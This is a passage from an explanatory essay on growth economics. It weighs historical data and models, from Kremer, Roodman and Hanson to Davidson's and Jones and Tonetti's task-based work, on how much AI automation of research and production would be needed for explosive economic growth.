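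That last number depends on the equation being correct, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared the next observation with its predictions. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low. Growth in the nineteenth century was therefore faster than the earlier pattern implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

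His series is also less independent of Kremer's than it looks. Its value for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by an estimated subsistence income of $400 each, and until 1800 most growth in world product came from population growth. Errors in the ancient population figures therefore become errors in his series.

Like Ord, Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. In one simulation he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up. Output exploded, exhausted the resources and collapsed.

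### When richer people had fewer children

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But its growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved over the following decades.

Around 1880, fertility in the richest countries began to fall while incomes kept rising. This shift from large families to small ones is called the demographic transition, and Kremer's fuller model includes it. In the model, population can grow only so fast, because even well-fed families have a limited number of children. As technology advances faster, population eventually cannot keep up, and income per person rises instead of returning to ȳ. At high incomes, people have fewer children, perhaps because their time is worth more or because they spend more on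 educating each child. Population growth then slows even though technology is still improving.

Davidson uses the transition to explain why growth accelerated for millennia and then stopped accelerating. Before 1880, more ideas led to more output, which led to more people, who had more ideas. Afterwards, more output made people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer supplied more researchers.

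The condition for accelerating growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows how large the change was. Growth accelerates when the return to research plus the exponent on accumulable inputs is above 1. When people and capital can both accumulate, that exponent is 1 minus land's share, or between 0.67 and 0.9 on the figures above. Adding a return to research of 0.32 gives a total between 0.99 and 1.22. When only capital can accumulate, the exponent is about 0.3 and the total is about 0.62, well below 1.

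Research effort kept rising after the transition because the population grew and a larger share of people did research, and this kept growth from collapsing. Davidson puts the probability that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income at about 75%. He adds that economists have struggled to explain constant growth, because most models produce it only when some parameter has exactly the right value. The past 150 years may therefore be a transitional period between accelerating and slowing growth.

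AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers if AI systems can do people's work, because output could then buy more AI systems. Davidson concludes that explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

The dates do not fit Davidson's account perfectly. World population growth kept rising until 1968, because poorer countries made the demographic transition later, but income per person in the leading economies had been growing steadily since about 1900. The account fits best if the relevant population is that of the countries doing most of the research.

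### How good are the early data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) rejects the premise that there was a long acceleration to explain. He examined several sets of early population estimates, including archaeological ones, and found very little support for continuous acceleration since the beginning of farming. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as continuous acceleration does.

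The population estimates that Kremer collected are very uncertain. For 4000 BC, his main series gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, the estimates include 170 million and 300 million. With 170 million, population grew by 0.037% a year before that date and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, so growth appears to accelerate. If the true figure was 50% higher, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth does not accelerate.

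Kremer expected measurement error and argued that it does little harm, because early growth was so close to zero that even a large proportional error is tiny in absolute terms. Such errors therefore barely change the slope of his regression, but for the same reason the slope depends mostly on recent centuries. The regression can show that growth was higher when population was in the billions without establishing that growth rose smoothly before 1500.

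In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration, because growth also rose over the better-documented centuries after 1500 and a model with several separate jumps has more parameters to adjust. Davidson replied that one slow transition between 1500 and 1900 would look much the same as continuous acceleration.

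Roodman responds that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth is proportional to the size of the economy, which is the case B = 1, but any B above zero gives acceleration. Roodman still agrees that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may all be in the past.

### Separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson developed the episodic view into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The paper describes world product since two million BC as a sequence of economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A faster-growing economy takes over once it becomes large enough.

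| Mode | Doubling time | Year it becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a smooth accelerating curve that reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because it has more adjustable parameters. In the model's last row, world product approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, but Roodman reports that it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

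Growth could accelerate again even if it comes in separate modes. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and Hanson extrapolated from these three jumps to a next mode with a doubling time of one to three weeks. Using the same method, he estimated that the next mode would arrive in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. Roodman adds that if faster modes keep arriving, each sooner than the last, the sequence still approaches a singularity.

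Hanson's model differs from Kremer's mainly in the cause of faster growth. For Kremer, the cause is more people, so an AI workforce that grows with output should also speed up growth. Hanson suggests instead that a new growth mode becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. On that view AI might start a new mode, but we could not predict one just because the number of researchers was again growing with output.

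### Has humanity already run the experiment?

A common objection to an AI-driven explosion is that people have always used tools to make better tools. Metalworkers used their instruments to make finer ones, and engineers design computer chips on computers. If this were enough to cause an explosion, the objection goes, one should have happened already.

Over the long run, growth sped up a great deal. In Davidson's figures, world product growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first date depends on the data that Garfinkel distrusts, but the rise between 1400 and 1900 does not. So the objection rests on the period since about 1900, when tools improved greatly and growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year.

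The usual reply is that better tools in this period made researchers more productive but did not create more of them. A century in which better technology did not lead to more births is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which better technology supplies more researchers directly.

Sceptics can answer that US research effort rose many times over for other reasons, and growth still did not speed up. If that many extra researchers only kept growth roughly steady, it is hard to see why extra AI systems would make it accelerate sharply.

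Semi-endogenous theory can explain the sceptic's evidence, because it predicts only steady growth from steadily rising research effort. But the evidence also shows how weak the link from research to technology has been. At an economy-wide return of 0.32, a feedback loop that improves only ideas slows down even if every researcher is automated. It could accelerate only if output also went into machines, AI workers and the other inputs to production.

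The economic history before 1880 doesn't support an explosion in the narrower software loop either. Growth did accelerate while population still responded to output, at least in the last few centuries before the transition. Under Kremer's assumptions, though, that required only a return to research above land's share of output. With a land share of one third and a return of 0.5, a preindustrial economy would have grown faster and faster. With the same return, an AI workforce improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips would slow down from the start.

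## How much research must be automated before growth becomes explosive?

An economy can strengthen the feedback from research by investing part of its output in machines. The machines do part of the research, the research raises output, and some of the added output goes into more machines. The strength of this larger loop depends on how many tasks machines can do, in research and in the rest of the economy.

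### One research sector with capital

Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out when such a loop explodes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which circulated as a working paper in 2017. In the notation used here, their economy looks like this:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY − depreciation

dA/dt = δ (K^κ L^(1−κ))^λ A^(1−β)

K is the stock of machines and buildings, and α is now capital's share of output. The economy invests a constant fraction s of its output. Capital's share in research is κ, and people have the rest. A is again the ideas of the whole economy. Population and the fractions of people and capital used in research are constant, and δ absorbs those fractions.

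Suppose that technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1% at once. Investment rises with it, so the capital stock starts to grow, and the extra capital raises output further. With α = 0.4 the total increase in output is 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …, which comes to 1/(1−α), or 1.67%. Capital eventually rises by the same percentage. Research effort rises by only κ times that, because capital is one input among others, and each 1% of extra research effort eventually yields r% more technology. One trip around the loop therefore turns the original 1% into a further improvement of G percent, where

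G = r κ / (1−α)

If this gain is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before and the effect dies out. If it is exactly 1, the economy grows at a constant rate even with a constant population. If it is above 1, each trip adds more than the last, and growth is explosive.

The actual economy is far below the threshold. With β = 3.1 (a return to research of 0.32), a labor share of 0.6 and a capital share of 0.1 in research, G is 0.32 × 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.05. A 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to a further improvement of 0.05%, which leads to another of 0.003%. If population grows at 1% a year, adding capital to research raises the long-run growth of ideas from 0.32% to about 0.34% a year. Even if machines did all the research (κ = 1), G would be only 0.53.

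Aghion and colleagues stress that the gain can exceed 1 without full automation. In their example, capital has a weight of one half in both production and research, and β is also one half. Growth then explodes if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%. The equations above meet this condition, since the same improvement raises output by 1%. The example depends heavily on ideas being easy to find. With the same capital weights but a β of 3.1, the gain falls from 2 to 0.32.

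The condition is exact, although its proof has an odd history. The economist Philip Trammell found that the last step of the original proof was wrong and supplied a correct one. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a shorter proof that he obtained by giving the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. It replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^β. This change of variables removes the diminishing returns that each stock has to itself and, if one ignores depreciation, leaves two simple equations:

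dk/dt ∝ a^p, where p = 1/β

da/dt ∝ k^q, where q = κλ/(1−α)

Ideas help build capital, which in turn helps produce ideas, and the gain from this feedback is G = p × q. Combining the two effects shows that da/dt eventually grows at least as fast as a raised to the power q(p+1)/(q+1). This power exceeds 1 exactly when pq does, and growth then reaches a singularity, as it did for software. Depreciation doesn't change the threshold, because machines wear out in proportion to their number, while the feedback grows more than proportionally and outweighs the wear once the economy is large enough.

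### What automation does to the weights

So far κ and α have been fixed numbers. Automation changes them, and economists usually model the change with tasks, following a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Work consists of a large number of different tasks, all of them necessary. AI does a fraction f of them and people do the rest. If M is the amount of AI labor and L the number of people, the simplest version makes the total labor input

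N = constant × M^f × L^(1−f)

The automated share, f, is the exponent on AI labor. If f is 0.2, a 1% increase in AI labor raises the labor input by 0.2%, and a hundredfold increase multiplies the labor input by about 2.5.

In ordinary production, labor of all kinds has a weight of 0.6 and capital a weight of 0.4. If AI takes over a fifth of the labor tasks, AI labor gets a weight of 0.12 (a fifth of 0.6). AI labor runs on chips, which can be bought with output like other machines, so the total weight on accumulable inputs rises from 0.4 to 0.52. The weight on people, whose number does not respond to output, falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and would fall to zero if AI took over all the labor tasks (f = 1).

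This equation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. When automated tasks become cheaper, the economy uses proportionally more of them, so their share of spending stays constant. The tasks left to people slow growth but never cap output, because enough AI labor can make up for any shortage of human labor. With σ below 1, the scarce human tasks would eventually limit output. Setting σ to 1 therefore makes explosive growth easier to reach than a lower value would.

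### The condition for four kinds of work

Davidson and colleagues apply the task model to production and to several kinds of research at once. This matters because automating work on a technology with high research returns, such as computer chips, can be much more valuable than the technology's size suggests.

AI labor in their model is the product of three things: how much the economy has spent on chips, how much computing each dollar buys (H) and how much AI work software gets out of that computing (S). A is now the technology used in the rest of the economy. Growth is explosive when

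f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A / (1−α) > 1

Each f is the fraction of labor tasks that AI performs in one kind of work, and each r is the return to research there. The left side is again a loop gain. It adds up how much new AI labor results from 1% more of the existing AI labor:

- **Goods production, f_Y.** With 1% more AI labor, the labor input to goods and services rises by f_Y percent. Once capital has caught up, output rises by the same percentage, and so does spending on chips.
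- **Software research, f_S r_S.** Research effort on software rises by f_S percent. Software efficiency rises by r_S times as much, and the same chips then run that many more AI workers.
- **Chip research, f_H r_H.** Better chip designs and manufacturing methods give more computing for each dollar, so AI labor increases even if spending does not.
- **General research, f_A r_A / (1−α).** Technology in the rest of the economy improves by f_A r_A percent. It adds to AI labor only by making the economy richer, and the division by 1−α accounts for the capital that people accumulate as output rises.

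The contributions add up because every loop in this version passes through AI labor. If f_S is 1 and the other shares are zero, the condition reduces to r_S > 1, the threshold for software on a fixed stock of chips.

The general theory covers networks in which one field of research also helps another directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain how to test for explosive growth there. One makes a table of how much a 1% increase in each stock, such as software or computing, speeds up the accumulation of every other stock. Growth is explosive if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. (The dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies a change once all the loops have run.)

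### How much automation is enough?

To put numbers on the condition, Davidson and colleagues use a return of 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, both from the data of Bloom and colleagues. For software they use a return of 1, based on estimates of progress in language models. With a labor share of 0.6, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1

| Where AI does tasks | Gain if it does all of them | Share of tasks needed |
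|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of work equally | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Goods production and general research | 1.53 | 65% |
| Software research only | 1 | About 100% |
| Goods production only | 1 | About 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | Not enough at any share |

If AI did 13% of the tasks in every kind of work, growth would eventually become explosive. The threshold is this low because of software and chip research, and it would be 65% in an economy without them as separate sectors. Automating one percentage point of the tasks in chip research contributes as much toward explosive growth as automating five in goods production or more than nine in general research.

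This ranking does not follow sector size, since chip research employs few people and goods production employs nearly everyone. A chip researcher's work counts for so much because better chips multiply the AI labor available to all four sectors, and because past chip research produced so many doublings.

Full automation of software research or of goods production, on its own, puts the economy exactly at the threshold. In the case of goods production, machines and AI workers make more machines and AI workers, and twice as many of them produce twice as much. Output is then proportional to capital, so the economy can grow forever without additional people. Aghion and colleagues write the growth rate of output in this case as

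g_Y = g + sA − depreciation

where g is the growth rate of technology. If the economy invests 20% of output and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, the term sA is 10%. Technology that improves by 1% a year doubles A in 70 years, and sA is then 20%.

Growth therefore keeps rising as long as somebody keeps improving technology, but output stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion and call a singularity a Type II explosion. If AI also contributes to the research, even a little, the gain exceeds 1 and the explosion becomes Type II.

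In this model, automating general research would not make growth explosive, even if AI did all of it. With no people in the laboratories, a 1% increase in AI labor would raise technology by 0.32%, which would increase output and investment enough to add another 0.53% to AI labor. Each further round would be smaller, and together these rounds would add little more than another 1%. In a review of the economics of AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

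### Why 8% and 13% are so different

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the same model, reports that AI would have to do 8% of tasks to double the economy's growth rate. At 13%, growth would no longer settle at a steady rate. The last five percentage points before that matter so much because the formula for the growth rate has a denominator that shrinks as AI does more tasks, reaching zero at 13%.

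Suppose that AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere and that the human workforce grows at rate n. In each kind of work the labor input, human and AI together, grows at

ℓ = f g_M + (1−f) n

where g_M is the growth rate of AI labor. Each 1% of growth in the labor input produces 7.53% more AI labor through the four loops, so on a balanced growth path g_M is 7.53ℓ. Substituting this into the first equation gives

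ℓ = n (1−f) / (1 − 7.53f)

Output grows at 1.53 times ℓ. With a workforce that grows by 1% a year, the long-run results are as follows.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Long-run growth of total output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% a year |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 14% |
| 13% | 65% |
| 13.3% and above | No balanced path |

In this simplified version, growth doubles when about 7% of tasks are automated, slightly below the 8% in the column. The pattern is the same as for software efficiency near r = 1. Raising the automated share from 5% to 8% adds little more than one percentage point to growth, while raising it from 12% to 13% adds about fifty.

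An economist who watched only the early stages of automation would therefore underestimate what comes next. If AI did 5% of all tasks, long-run growth would be about 50% higher than before, but annual growth varies enough to hide much of that increase for years. The growth rates in the bottom rows are the least reliable, because a small error in any of the returns moves the threshold and changes them greatly. If the return for chips were 4.5 instead of 5, the threshold would be 14.2%, and long-run growth at 13% automation would be about 16% a year.

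Growth also takes time to reach its long-run rate. Davidson and colleagues note that when the gain is only slightly above 1, output may take many decades to diverge. In the model, an economy with 14% automation is explosive, but its gain is only 1.05, so for a long time it would be hard to distinguish from an economy just below the threshold.

### Simulating a singularity

To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues simulate a simple version of the model calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, the model reaches a singularity in about six years. If AI instead does 15% of the tasks in every kind of work, including software research, the singularity takes 16 years, and with 20% it takes nine.

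Under this condition, automating 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors matters because software research alone gives a gain of exactly 1. At that gain, with a constant number of chips, software would improve at a steady exponential rate and growth would not explode. The 5% adds 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.53), or 0.33, for a total of 1.33.

The same contribution lowers the return to software research, r_S, needed for explosive growth. If AI automated only software research, r_S would have to exceed 1, but with 5% automation in the other sectors, 0.67 is enough. An estimate somewhat below 1 therefore does not rule out an explosion, but the explosion would then depend on chips and investment, which would delay it.

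A case with a higher gain can have a later date. Uniform automation of 20% has a gain of 1.51, compared with 1.33 in the six-year case, but takes three years longer. This is likely because software can respond almost immediately, whereas companies have to design, buy and install chips. When AI does all the software research, all additional AI labor goes into a technology that is already improving very quickly. With 20% automation, the loops depend mostly on chips.

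### The starting point and the investment it needs

The simulation starts from a balanced growth path, on which spending on chips is a constant share of output. The AI industry is not on such a path. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Chips that improve at the pace of Moore's Law, doubling every two years, would account for a factor of about 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 2.3 has to come from higher spending.

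No economy can raise spending on one product that fast for long. If an industry spent 1% of output on chips and multiplied its spending by 2.3 each year, it would use up all output in about five and a half years, before the simulation reaches its singularity. A balanced path that reproduces recent growth in computing therefore requires implausibly high investment rates. If spending levels off instead, computing grows more slowly than the trend and the singularity comes later.

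This objection bears much more on when growth becomes explosive than on how much research must be automated. That threshold depends on the gain around the feedback loop, which a slower start does not change. A slower start can still matter to a forecast, because an economy that crosses the threshold while its computing grows slowly may spend decades at growth rates that look ordinary.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a smaller version of the investment loop that is already operating. Their measure of output can represent one AI company's revenue as well as a country's GDP. More capable models bring in more revenue, which buys chips and data to improve the next models. One company can continue this for some time without noticeably affecting the whole economy, because it buys its chips from a much larger market. The limit appears when the industry becomes a large part of that market.

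Their version of the condition also includes an economic loop. A better model raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, which in turn make a better model. If this loop alone had a gain above 1, capabilities would accelerate even if algorithms didn't improve. They expect economic loops like this one to be slower than the software loop and leave them out of their main calibration. Including them would also add five quantities to measure, such as how much output rises when AI capabilities improve.

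Investment must also be worthwhile for the people who make it. Aghion and colleagues model a case in which each innovation displaces the one before it and takes two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. As the machines get faster, a new product has less time to earn money before another replaces it. In the limit, as the time between innovations falls to zero, the private return to human research also falls to zero and growth tapers off. This case requires a step that only people can perform, so it does not apply to fully automated research. By contrast, the simple model holds the fraction of resources going into research constant, whatever the return.

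### Land and other fixed factors

Some inputs cannot accumulate at all. Land, which held down preindustrial incomes in Kremer's model, is the usual example.

Suppose that production gives land a weight of 0.1, labor 0.6 and capital 0.3. One percent more labor input now raises output, after capital has adjusted, by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86%, instead of 1%. The coefficient on goods production falls to 0.86 and the one on general research from 0.53 to 0.46. The condition becomes

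0.86 f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.46 f_A > 1

Including land raises the uniform threshold only from 13.3% to 13.7%, because most of the gain comes from chip and software research, and neither uses much land. If research also needed a fixed input with a weight of 0.1, the threshold would be 15%.

Including land makes a much bigger difference to an economy that relies on automated production. The fully automated factory economy then has a gain of 0.86, so without technical progress its growth eventually stops. Each doubling of machines and AI workers has to share the same land and produces less than a doubling of output. Fully automating both goods production and general research still gives a gain of 1.31, which is above the threshold even without progress in computing.

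These small effects depend on σ being 1 here as well. If nothing could substitute for an input such as land, a scarce mineral or the energy that chips consume, a weight of 0.1 today would be a poor guide to its importance in an economy a thousand times larger.

### How much depends on chips

The thresholds are low mainly because the return to chip research is 5. The table shows them for smaller chip returns. Its last column gives the smallest return to software research that would produce explosive growth if AI did all the software research and 5% of the other tasks.

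| r_H | All kinds of work equally | Software and chip research | Chip research only | r_S needed with 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 50% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 0.87 |
| 0.32 | 35% | 76% | Not enough | 0.91 |

If chips were no easier to improve than technology in general, the uniform threshold would be 35%, nearly three times as high. It would still be well below full automation because software research also contributes. In the six-year case, the gain would fall from 1.33 to 1.09 but stay above 1, and the singularity would come later.

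A figure of 5 is a reasonable summary of the past. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest and broadest counts of semiconductor research imply returns of roughly 7 and 4.6. It is less clear whether the next doublings will be as easy to achieve as the earlier ones. The estimate covers several decades in which engineers made transistors smaller, and transistors cannot shrink forever. It also measures the number of transistors on a chip, which is related to, but not the same as, the amount of AI work a dollar buys.

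In 2025, Forethought used early mathematical results from two of the four-sector model's developers to roughly estimate the probability that each loop would sustain acceleration by itself. It gave about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software estimate is consistent with a return near 1. The chip technology estimate is much lower than a return of 5 would suggest if that return were certain to continue.

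The share of chip research that AI can take over is a separate uncertainty. Circuits can be designed at a computer, but developing a new manufacturing process also requires people to run experiments in factories with expensive equipment. If AI could do only the design tasks, f_H might stay low even with excellent AI engineers. In the model, additional AI labor can also speed up chip research without limit. In practice, a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades to develop, and if AI cannot shorten some of the steps, chips would improve more slowly than the model implies.

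The condition also assumes that AI researchers face the same diminishing returns as people. Aghion and colleagues suggest that whether they do depends on why ideas get harder to find. If the reason is that each new scientist has more to learn before reaching the frontier, AI might avoid this problem by absorbing far more of the literature, and the return to research would rise. If the reason is that the easy discoveries have already been made, AI would face the same difficulty as people.

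Computers now do much of the arithmetic and clerical work that people did in 1950, and computation is about 10^11 times faster than during the Second World War. Yet economic growth did not accelerate, which Aghion and colleagues regard as a cautionary tale. One reason is that people designed the chips, so faster computers did little to speed up chip research. But the task model with σ = 1 implies that vastly cheaper computation should have kept raising output in proportion to the share of tasks computers do. One explanation for the lack of acceleration is that automated tasks count for less and less as they become abundant. If so, the thresholds of 13% to 20% are too low.

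## What if AI cannot replace every input to research?

The thresholds of 13% to 20% assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, so that enough AI labor can make up for any shortage of people. Much research does not allow this substitution. For example, a team that can write code instantly still has to choose which experiment to run, and more code does not make up for a bad choice. If σ is below 1, the scarcest input, which could be human work or computing for experiments, limits how much research gets done. AI researchers could then become extremely numerous without making research much faster.

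### When people still do a tenth of the tasks

Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks, and that task i receives the input x_i. Research effort is then

R = [average of x_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with a tiny input adds a lot to the average and pulls R down, while a task with an enormous input adds almost nothing. At σ = 0.5 the equation works like average speed on a journey. However fast a driver covers the first nine tenths of the distance, the trip takes at least a tenth of the usual time if the last tenth is driven at the usual speed.

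Suppose AI takes over 90% of the tasks, and the people who used to do all of them concentrate on the other 10%. The table shows research effort as a multiple of what these people produced without AI.

| AI workers per person | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 87 | 55 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 93 | 27 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 100 | 27 |

The first ten AI workers per person are equally useful in all three columns, because human work is not yet scarce. At σ = 0.3, going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. If people do a share h of the tasks, the most that unlimited AI labor can achieve is

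R_max = L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of people. This assumes that they can all switch to the remaining tasks. If they cannot, the exponent shrinks to −σ/(1−σ), and the limits fall from 100 and 27 to 10 and 2.7.

A limit on R removes the feedback that made software growth explosive. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, where the return to research is 1.2, software efficiency became infinite after 9.1 years. If people keep 10% of the tasks and σ is 0.3, efficiency stays finite even with unlimited AI labor from the first day. Growth starts about seven times faster than before automation, then slows because research effort is constant again. After ten years, software is about 1,600 times better and improving by roughly 20% a year, compared with about 42 times better if human researchers had worked without AI.

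The limit rises quickly as people's share of the tasks shrinks. When people do 1% of the tasks, the limit is 720 at σ = 0.3 and 10,000 at σ = 0.5.

### Automation that never finishes

Aghion and colleagues used tasks with σ below 1 to explain how automation could continue for centuries without explosive growth. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. People crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, so each task gets more labor, and effective labor grows at the rate x/(1−σ). If x is 1.7% and σ is 0.3, effective labor grows about 2.4% a year even with no population growth. Multiplying this by a return to research of 0.32 gives idea growth of about 0.8% a year.

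In this model, automation replaces population growth as the source of rising research effort, and growth stays steady. As machines become abundant, the tasks they do get cheaper and take a smaller share of spending, while new automation raises that share by adding to the tasks machines do. The first effect is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described how spending shifts toward activities whose productivity improves slowly. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what the economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

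By contrast, if machines can do every task in both production and research, explosive growth becomes possible because no scarce human task remains. In the software model, people's share of tasks (h) is then zero, R_max disappears, and research labor is again C × A. A laboratory that automates 99% of its tasks can therefore differ in the long run from one that automates all of them, although the two might look alike for years.

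### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

The model needs a value for σ and a rate of automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assumed a value for σ, based mainly on earlier studies, and measured the rate of automation in the US economy. Their draft is preliminary, and they warn that its numbers may change.

One calibration sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labor find an elasticity below 1. A literature review argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These studies let firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes it easier to substitute capital for labor. The elasticity between tasks should therefore be lower than these estimates.

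Computers provide a second piece of evidence that σ is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are used for far more tasks. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ were 1, the spread of computers to more tasks should have raised that share. Cheaper computing lowers the share only if σ is below 1.

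Jones and Tonetti measured automation by having a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. All the tasks existed throughout the period, and people could in principle do them. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks people still did, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

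Automating a task raises productivity mainly after the switch, because machines keep getting better at the task much faster than people would have. The switch itself adds little, since a firm makes it when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity on automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity on the others. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

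The language model's labels are the least reliable part of this analysis, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement heroic. If automation was only half as fast as the labels imply, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. With σ at 0.1 and the original labels, the lost productivity growth falls to 57%. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms first automate the tasks with above-average labor costs. One argument for that is Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess or inverting matrices, are often easy for machines.

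### Growth paths with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, and machines take over a task once they are cheaper than people. Automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines and lead to further automation. The simulation uses λ = 1 and β = 3 for research and assumes that population grows by 1% a year.

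In one version of the simulation, machines keep improving at their past rate in private business, and in the other, every machine in the economy improves at the computer industry's rate.

| | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
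| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, near 10% in 2040 |
| Loop gain | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| If the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero | Growth approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

In the private business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at the old growth rate. Jones and Tonetti also vary the fraction of tasks that machines can never do. Growth ends up low if the fraction is 3%, explodes if it is zero, and becomes fast and steady if it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

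In the computer version, the loop gain is more than twice the threshold, but income still takes about forty years to diverge. Growth stays moderate while people do some of the essential tasks, and explodes once no essential tasks need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth never explodes and eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

The private business version is close enough to the threshold that modest changes to the inputs would move it across. Jones and Tonetti approximate the gain as the sum of human productivity growth and x/(1−σ), divided by the growth rate of total output. With σ = 0.3, the gain is about 1. Raising σ to 0.5 and holding the other numbers fixed gives 1.3, which is explosive. Halving the automation rate instead gives 0.57.

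### How much one weak link can hold back

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the argument for a wider audience. He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth. But although computers invert matrices very quickly, people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, so he expects large gains only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. He adds that because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain, harm could arrive sooner than the benefits.

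The calculation behind this view asks what would happen if AI did some group of tasks without any limit. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer might be a third of GDP, and an unlimited supply would raise GDP by about 19% at σ = 0.3. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives the same 19% but describes it as the gain from replacing half of all inputs. At σ = 0.3, that gain would be 35%.

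The 19% figure leaves out the other work that office workers could do after AI takes over their jobs. If they were as useful in that work as the workers and machines already in place, the remaining two thirds of the economy would have 50% more inputs, and GDP would rise by about 79%. The software figure covers only the tasks that software does now. Cheap software matters more if it also takes over tasks that people currently do, as it does in the Jones and Tonetti simulations.

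Jones's slides for a talk of the same title in May 2026 include a faster version of the computer case, in which growth starts at 4.7% a year and later reaches 7.3% and 13%. Bayesian Investor, who heard a version of the talk, argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even 13% by 2040 is too low. He agrees with Jones that weak links slow growth, but he expects growth of at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will remove those links earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

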